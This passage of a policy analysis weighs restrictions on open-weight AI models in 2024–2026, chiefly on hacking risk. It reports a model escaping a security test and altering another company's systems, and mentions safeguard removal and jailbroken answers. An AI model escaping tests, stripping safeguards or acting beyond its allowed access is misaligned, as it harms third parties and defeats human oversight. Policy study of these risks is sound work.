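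Opponents of restriction mostly argued that the evidence for it was weak. CSIS noted that malicious users were still using closed models, and that AI which finds software flaws might help defenders more than attackers. It also thought open models would keep the Pentagon from depending on a single supplier, a concern that also leads the armed forces to demand the technical data they need to repair their helicopters. It added that the Cold War limits on public-key cryptography, since repealed, had applied to a technology that online banking now relies on.

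NTIA's advice against restricting open models was right on the evidence of 2024. Those models were poor at hacking, so the case for restricting them did not meet the requirement that releasing weights add to the harm. Parts of NTIA's reasoning are now out of date, because open models can build exploits and agents can work for days, but its advice is still sound.

Monitoring works only if the government decides in advance what would make it act, and NTIA's plan for this was unfinished. NTIA wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in closed models and its arrival in open ones. For hacking, that is now roughly four to seven months, which leaves very little time to start writing a rule. An appendix gave a sample grid for deciding when to intervene, but it covers only weapons. The grid combines the education a weapon-maker would need with how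 easily they could buy the materials. Under the grid, if somebody with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon from unregulated materials, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

A similar grid for hacking could rate how skilled an attacker has to be to build a working exploit with the model, and how soon the targets install fixes. Firefox would score fairly well because it updates every week. A hospital scanner that only its manufacturer can update would score badly, but faster repairs might reduce the risk, as controls on materials would for a weapon. NTIA told officials to consider whether measures further downstream would work better than restricting weights.

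### SB 1047

SB 1047 went further than any other American measure of the period. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required a developer to assess before release whether its model could cause a "critical harm", such as a hugely destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer had to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If the risk was still unreasonable, it couldn't release the model. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. (An earlier set of amendments, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have started the audits in 2028.)

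The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) limits a "full shutdown" to training and to the copies a developer controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the duty in the same way. A company could therefore have published its weights and still complied by switching off its own servers, while everybody else's copies kept running.

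The treatment of modified copies was a bigger problem for open developers. Someone who spent more than $10 million and a very large amount of computing on fine-tuning a model became responsible for the result. With smaller changes, the altered model was meant to remain a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives wouldn't cause a critical harm. Removing a model's refusals can cost tens of dollars, so nearly every dangerous modification would have remained the original developer's concern. (Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covers only those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which looks like a drafting mistake. The testing duties clearly included the removal of safeguards.)

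De Gregorio argues that a standard like this quietly favours closed models. An open developer can't see what people do with its model or stop them changing it, so the standard holds it responsible for something it can't control. The reply is that the bill required reasonable care, not success. A company could strip the safeguards from its own model, test it, and publish if the results were acceptable, as OpenAI later did voluntarily with gpt-oss. A company couldn't publish a model that failed, but that was the purpose of the bill.

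Supporters thought critics exaggerated the burden. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That describes much of the bill but plays down the provision that could bar a model's release. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the groups that sponsored the bill, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

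Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, so the public might feel safe while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, and said that regulation should follow evidence about how AI was developing. He didn't mention open models. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month.

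Newsom's point about size applies well to most of the harms that remain without biology. Voice cloners and image generators are small, and so are the models best suited to a self-copying worm. The point is weaker for hacking, where the largest models have generally been the most dangerous. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also defines frontier models by the computing used to train them.

SB 1047 would have met the condition on severity, because the harms it covered were serious by definition. Its test for whether a model added to those harms excluded information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, but not information available only from other frontier models. A developer could therefore have had to withhold a model even though people could already download an equally dangerous one, in which case withholding it would have prevented nothing.

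In 2024 the bill's testing duties were justified, and its bar on publication was a precaution with little immediate effect, because no open model was good enough at hacking for it to apply. Today the bar would probably stop a Californian company from publishing a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and rightly, but it might also stop one from publishing a model as capable as GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. California also had no realistic way to enforce the bill against GLM-5.3's Chinese developer.

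### The export rule that spared open models

The Biden administration's last major AI rule took effect on 13 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It is best known for limiting sales of AI chips, but it would also have imposed the first US export controls on model weights (Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*). The controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Faegre Drinker, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*), a threshold that officials could raise or lower (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*).

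The White House justified the rule by pointing to weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. The rule placed no requirements on developers who published their weights, because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, since a foreign buyer could download the better one. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them online.

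The rule exempted open models because it was meant to keep the very best models from rivals, and in January 2025 those were closed. Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which was below the rule's threshold, so the rule wouldn't have covered it even without the exemption. The department could have reconsidered the exemption if open models had caught up.

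Withers had already argued for applying the logic of export controls to open weights. American limits on chip sales make it harder for Chinese companies to train large models, and a free American model lets them skip the training. He suggested allowing the spread of American models that matched Chinese ones or were slightly ahead, and discouraging the spread of the most advanced. He also expected open models to fall further behind because of rising costs, growing secrecy and a shortage of good training data.

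That forecast was wrong. A week after the rule took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model close to the frontier, and Chinese developers now publish the best open models. An American licence requirement for publishing weights would have failed the third condition then, and would fail it more clearly now, because it would mainly reduce the number of American models people could choose from. The exception would be an American model far ahead of any that Chinese developers had published.

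On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Steptoe reports that the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The decision did not change anything for open models.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reaches further than the American measures. De Gregorio points out that it applies to any model available in the EU, for instance on Hugging Face, wherever its developer is based. In principle, it therefore covers Chinese developers, which SB 1047 couldn't do.

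The Act exempts most open models from the documentation it requires for other general-purpose models, though their developers must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of these models have the same duties whether the model is open or closed. They must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

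De Gregorio criticises the exemption for not making clear what counts as "open-source". If the term requires publishing the training data, most open-weight models don't qualify. If publishing the weights is enough, risky models might escape scrutiny, though this problem is limited because a model with systemic risk loses the exemption whatever its licence. A capable model trained with less computing power could still be missed, although the European Commission can designate such models individually as posing systemic risk.

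A voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the Act. Besides biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, it names three risks that developers must always assess: cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation (the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers). Developers who sign the Code agree to release a model only if they judge these risks acceptable. The Act can therefore block publication, although the developer makes the first decision.

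Several of the usual safety measures make no sense for a model whose weights are published. De Gregorio, writing about a draft of the Code, lists access controls, monitoring and limits on how many requests a user can send. The duty to prevent theft of the weights is also pointless once anyone can download them. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but this wouldn't delete the copies people already have. Özcan and colleagues report that the final Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open models after release, and encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. This is the sensible way to apply the Code, because the developer has full control only before publication.

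Without biology, the case for the EU's duties depends on which of the other risks is involved:

- Cyber offence was reason enough for testing in 2025. It is now also reason enough to block an open model well beyond anything people can download, provided defenders would use the delay to fix flaws.
- Loss of control justifies testing. It doesn't yet justify blocking a release, since nobody has shown that a model would escape and survive attempts to remove it.
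- Harmful manipulation is the weakest ground for withholding weights. A closed developer can spot an influence campaign and ban the accounts behind it, so open weights probably add something to the danger. But older open models already write persuasive text, and withholding a better one would do little about the fake accounts and advertisements that carry it.

De Gregorio prefers controls on specific abilities that tests have demonstrated, such as reliably building exploits, and would treat the amount of computing only as a rough guide. This approach fits the evidence better than a single threshold. But the ability to hack may be inseparable from ordinary coding skill.

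### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the easiest of these measures to justify because they require so little. Large developers have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, describe each new frontier model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Its security requirements apply to unreleased weights, so a developer doesn't break them by publishing a model.

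The laws would still be justified without biology, but they would miss the danger with the strongest evidence, because they don't cover cyberattacks that a person supervises. Extending developers' plans to cover supervised hacking would add little cost, since many developers already test for it.

Officials will also learn less from incident reports about open models, because their developers have no logs to examine. Others would have to do that part of the monitoring, such as companies that rent out computing power or security firms that investigate break-ins.

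Like SB 1047, the first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban. Removing it gave up almost no protection in 2025, when open models were still mediocre at hacking.

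## Would the restrictions debated in 2026 be justified without biology?

The danger of cyberattack is enough to justify mandatory testing of the most capable models. It would probably also justify delaying a model that is much better at hacking than any model people can already download. It doesn't justify stopping American companies from using Chinese open models, the idea that set off the July 2026 debate. The risk of biological misuse wouldn't justify that either, because a terrorist wouldn't obey a rule aimed at American businesses.

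### The July dispute

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Ferrari (2026) reports in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that the model ranked fourth on one independent index, behind Claude Fable 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It also cost much less to use than the leading American models.

Four days later Axios reported that Trump administration officials were looking for ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays the report, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings as alternatives to an outright ban. Officials had also considered the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would stop Americans using a listed company's technology without a government licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*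 (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of government agencies had approved the listings in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that the stated reason in July was cybersecurity. But within days, officials were talking about theft. Uren quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accusing Moonshot of covertly using American models to train its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and blacklisting were both possible.

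China was considering limits too. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. That same month, President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai.

The technology companies that signed Microsoft's open letter on 24 July argued that the risks of open weights were real but that prohibition was the wrong response. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They also defended distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) as a normal technique and said targeted legal action could deal with unlawful copying.

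Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic didn't sign. Axios reports that David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The signatories had business reasons too. According to a news report quoted by Techdirt, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to tighten restrictions, which could make the two companies' lead permanent. Some of these executives' companies make open models or sell hardware to people who run them. Both sides stood to gain from their arguments, so their motives don't help much in choosing between them.

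Anthropic's statement of 27 July, written by Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever sought a ban. Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for war or repression. He points out that it doesn't matter for this purpose whether the models are open, since the most dangerous one might be a secret model that only an army can use. Cyberattacks, biological attacks and misalignment come second. He made three demands:

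- Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stop smuggling.
- Stop "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.
- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The technology blog Techdirt replied, in the full headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), that Anthropic only wanted to ban everything that makes such models good. This criticism is partly right, because a strict enough standard would keep the strongest open models off the internet. But Amodei welcomed proposals that would fully exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities. He also wants testing to settle whether open models are riskier, which someone who had already decided to ban them would not propose.

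### What governments had done by December

Very little of what people argued about in July became a rule.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US ban on companies' use of Chinese models | no such ban |
| US sanctions or blacklisting of Chinese AI developers | threatened, but none by mid-November |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models by US companies | officials considering it in November |
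| US voluntary review of new models | operating, but apparently not for open models |
| US limits on remote use of advanced chips | new rules in November |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress | not law |
| China's registration of AI technology exports | in force since 16 October |
| China's new list of banned and restricted AI exports | draft |

The disclosure plan would require companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, to disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story, describes the plan as a way to discourage such use without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. Two Republican House committee chairmen are also investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI.

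China has proposed going further than the United States. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries published a draft export-control list that includes 23 AI technologies. According to the state news agency Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would require licences to export technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. The commerce ministry said the AI controls were meant to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. It didn't mention biological weapons in defending them, although the same draft covers some biomedical technologies.

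The draft would place few restrictions on open models. Companies that publish AI technology would get a licence almost automatically, and technology that is already public would need none. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the consultation ran until 15 November.

Until the final list takes effect, exporters only have to register before exporting. On the registration form, they must give the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the deal, according to the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announcement *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It isn't obvious how to fill these in for a file that anyone in the world can download for free. Even so, *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed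 their registration for open release by 22 October. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to state television said AI companies could carry on selling "as usual".

### Which reasons are about safety

Most of the anger in Washington was about copying, dependence and data, which are not reasons to think open weights are dangerous. For example, Kimi K3 is equally good at hacking whether or not Moonshot copied American models to build it.

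Distillation may also explain less of Chinese developers' progress than officials think. Uren cites two doubters, Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball. Ball didn't think distillation could account for K3's performance, even though he works at OpenAI, which has good reason to complain about being copied. Anthropic, however, says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, stopping it would lengthen the lag and give defenders more time to fix software, but that extra time would be a side effect of a commercial dispute.

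Some fear that American companies will come to depend on cheap Chinese models, giving Beijing power over them. This is a more serious risk with a service that someone in China can switch off than with a model on a company's own server, though a company with its own copy might still stop getting new versions. Developers already depend on Chinese models too. Ferrari notes that Thinking Machines, an American company, trained its open model Inkling partly with the help of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. He says American companies' terms of service forbid using their models to train others in this way, and recommends changing the law so that Western developers can.

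Worries about data are a reason to favour open weights. Germany, Italy and Australia acted against DeepSeek's app in 2025, and the German and Italian cases concerned what happened to users' data. A model running on a company's own machines sends no data to China. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers.

Some people also object that open models discourage investment in better ones. Truth on the Market disputes this, and even if the objection were true, it would be a complaint about profits.

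That leaves hacking, misalignment and biology. Hacking grew the most as a reason for restrictions during 2026, and both governments now cite it. Most statements still mention biology too, often as the most vivid example. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes how a researcher asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and reports, "The model answered." This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that its answer would have helped anyone make the virus. MacCarthy's main argument doesn't need this example, because it rests on models that broke out of their tests and into other people's computers.

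### Banning use by American companies

A ban on use by American companies has to meet the same four conditions as withholding weights. Hacking is a serious harm, and open weights increasingly add to it, but the ban wouldn't reduce it. Amodei argues that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and a criminal in another country could still download the same file.

The ban could even help attackers. Hugging Face, an American company, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after American models blocked its requests. Under a ban, the company would have had to find another way to investigate while the intruder still held its passwords.

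The one safety reason for a business to be careful is that attackers can hijack some open models far more easily than the best closed ones. But this mostly endangers the business and its customers, and test results and warnings would help it choose a model. For government systems, a narrower rule makes sense. Ferrari suggests keeping unchecked models out of them with the kind of directive that removed the Russian company Kaspersky's software from federal networks in 2017.

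Disclosure would be much less burdensome than a ban but would do no more for safety. A customer who reads that Airbnb uses Qwen learns where the model came from, which is a poor guide to whether it is safe. Publishing how often hijacking attempts succeed against the deployed system would be more useful.

### Controlling exports

Export controls fit open weights badly because publishing a file sends it to every country at once. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic worked because Anthropic ran the models itself. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse at home.

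Such a control would also mainly restrict American developers, who still don't publish the strongest open models. Ferrari calls the 975-billion-parameter Inkling the strongest open model from a Western company as of July, but it was behind the Chinese ones.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at chokepoints, the places where a government can stop something. Chips are the obvious candidate. Anthropic argues that limiting them slows the training of models beyond the reach of American law, and in November the Trump administration issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips and servers (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). AsiaOne reports that chip controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese companies are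 finding workarounds.

Chip controls might therefore do more than any rule on publication to delay a dangerous Chinese open model. But they slow a model for designing medicines as much as one that writes exploits, and they give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. Cyber risk is a lesser reason for the controls. The main reason is military rivalry, which would be just as strong if every model were closed.

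China's own export controls are the ones that could stop the leading open developers from publishing. So far Beijing has chosen to let them publish. But if officials decided that a future model's weights were "malicious code generation" technology, the ban in the draft could apply to it. They would have to decide before the model came out, because the draft exempts anything already public, including GLM-5.3.

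### Approval before release

The voluntary American review scheme in President Trump's June order might have caught a dangerous open model, but it seems to leave open models out. The administration hasn't published the scheme's framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers, as Conner (2026) explains in *The Many Open Questions*. MacCarthy says open models are apparently exempt, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association.

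Testing open models less thoroughly than closed ones is backwards, because nobody can recall an open model if officials miss a problem. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees that as no reason to test it less thoroughly.

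Users can strip the safeguards out of an open model, so a common objection is that testing them is pointless. One answer is to test the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy answers instead that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. That answer is weak, because the developer of a closed model can stop them.

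Congress has three broader proposals, which Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They would affect published weights in different ways:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before anyone releases an advanced model. For a closed model, the regulator could approve cautiously and change its mind later. For open weights, the first decision would be final in practice, so it would need more evidence.
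- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. The power to block a model would protect people from a dangerous open one only if officials saw it before the developer posted it.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model before publication. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

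The liability rule could be a heavy burden on open developers. If a downloaded model broke into a company without being told to, the developer might have to pay for the actions of a copy it couldn't monitor or stop, unless the law made whoever was running the model responsible. But the rule covers only unintended actions, so it wouldn't apply when a hacker tells a model to attack somebody. It would therefore cover misalignment, for which the evidence about open models is thin, but not ordinary hacking, for which the evidence is strongest. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have much the same gap.

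Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If the length of hacking task that the best closed models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate the UK AI Security Institute measured, it would grow about 14-fold by then (2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14). Open models are only months behind, so one capable enough to justify the law could be public long before the law applied.

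The risk of hacking alone would justify a power to refuse approval for an open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, but not for a model like Kimi K3. By late August people could download GLM-5.3, so refusing K3 would have prevented very little. A sensible law would therefore compare each model with what people can already download, which SB 1047 didn't quite do.

Biology matters most to how long a refusal should last. A model that truly helped people make a pandemic virus might have to stay private for many years, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can. Hacking by itself therefore supports a delay whose length depends on how quickly maintainers fix the flaws the model can find. For hospital equipment, that delay could still be long.

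The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It restricts building models as well as publishing them, so closed developers would have to stop too. The argument for it depends on the risk of losing control of AI, and today's open models are not good evidence of that risk.

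### Testing open and closed models alike

Mandatory testing is the easiest of these ideas to defend. It costs little compared with the harm a serious attack could do, and it doesn't require deciding in advance that open models are worse. It would also produce the evidence of "real and demonstrated harms" that the letter's signatories asked for, although they didn't ask for compulsory tests.

MacCarthy thinks a testing requirement needs a ban on models that fail the tests. Such a ban brings back the difficulties of an approval system, but for far fewer models.

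Leaving out biology weakens the case for global testing, which would need China's agreement. Amodei thinks China might cooperate because neither it nor the United States wants AI to help people make biological weapons. But governments themselves hack, as the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude did. A government that wants strong hacking models may not want foreign officials to examine them.

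The two countries still have some common interest, since criminals attack companies in both, and China's draft lists attacks on critical infrastructure as a reason for control. In September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. MacCarthy would add pressure by making safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States. This might persuade a company that wants American customers, but someone who posts a model for free doesn't need to sell anything.

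### What a government can enforce

A ban would make illegal models harder to find, and most companies wouldn't use them. People mostly get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. Opponents often argue that weights spread around the world within minutes, so only law-abiding people would obey a ban. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the innocent.

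A law that made American cloud companies check for forbidden models would work better against large models than small ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them takes at least 18 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $45 to $72 an hour at the rental prices Air and colleagues used. The law would therefore inconvenience many attackers who wanted to run K3, though a determined group could rent chips abroad. It would do almost nothing to stop someone from running a 27-billion-parameter model on one chip at home.

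Takedowns would also come too late for models such as GLM-5.3, which many people have already downloaded. It is unclear whether trade law covers those copies. Ferrari says it is "unsettled at best" how export controls apply to a Chinese model already on a server in Dallas.

The First Amendment may protect publishing weights as speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint (forbidding a publication before it happens), and blocking a release of weights closely resembles it. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because people don't read them to learn what the author thinks, though researchers do publish and study them.

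In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

An approval requirement probably carries the greatest legal risk, since it stops publication until an official agrees. Requiring developers to test a model and hand over the results interferes less, though a court could still object. Without biology, the government would probably have a harder time in court, because it would have to show that a hacking model posed a danger serious and immediate enough to justify blocking publication. A demonstration like the Firefox experiment would help show this, but a general warning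 about cyber risk would not.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to justify each ban, decide quickly and go promptly to a judge. The same rules would suit model weights, and speed would matter for safety as well as for speech. A foreign developer might well publish an equally capable model during a six-month review.
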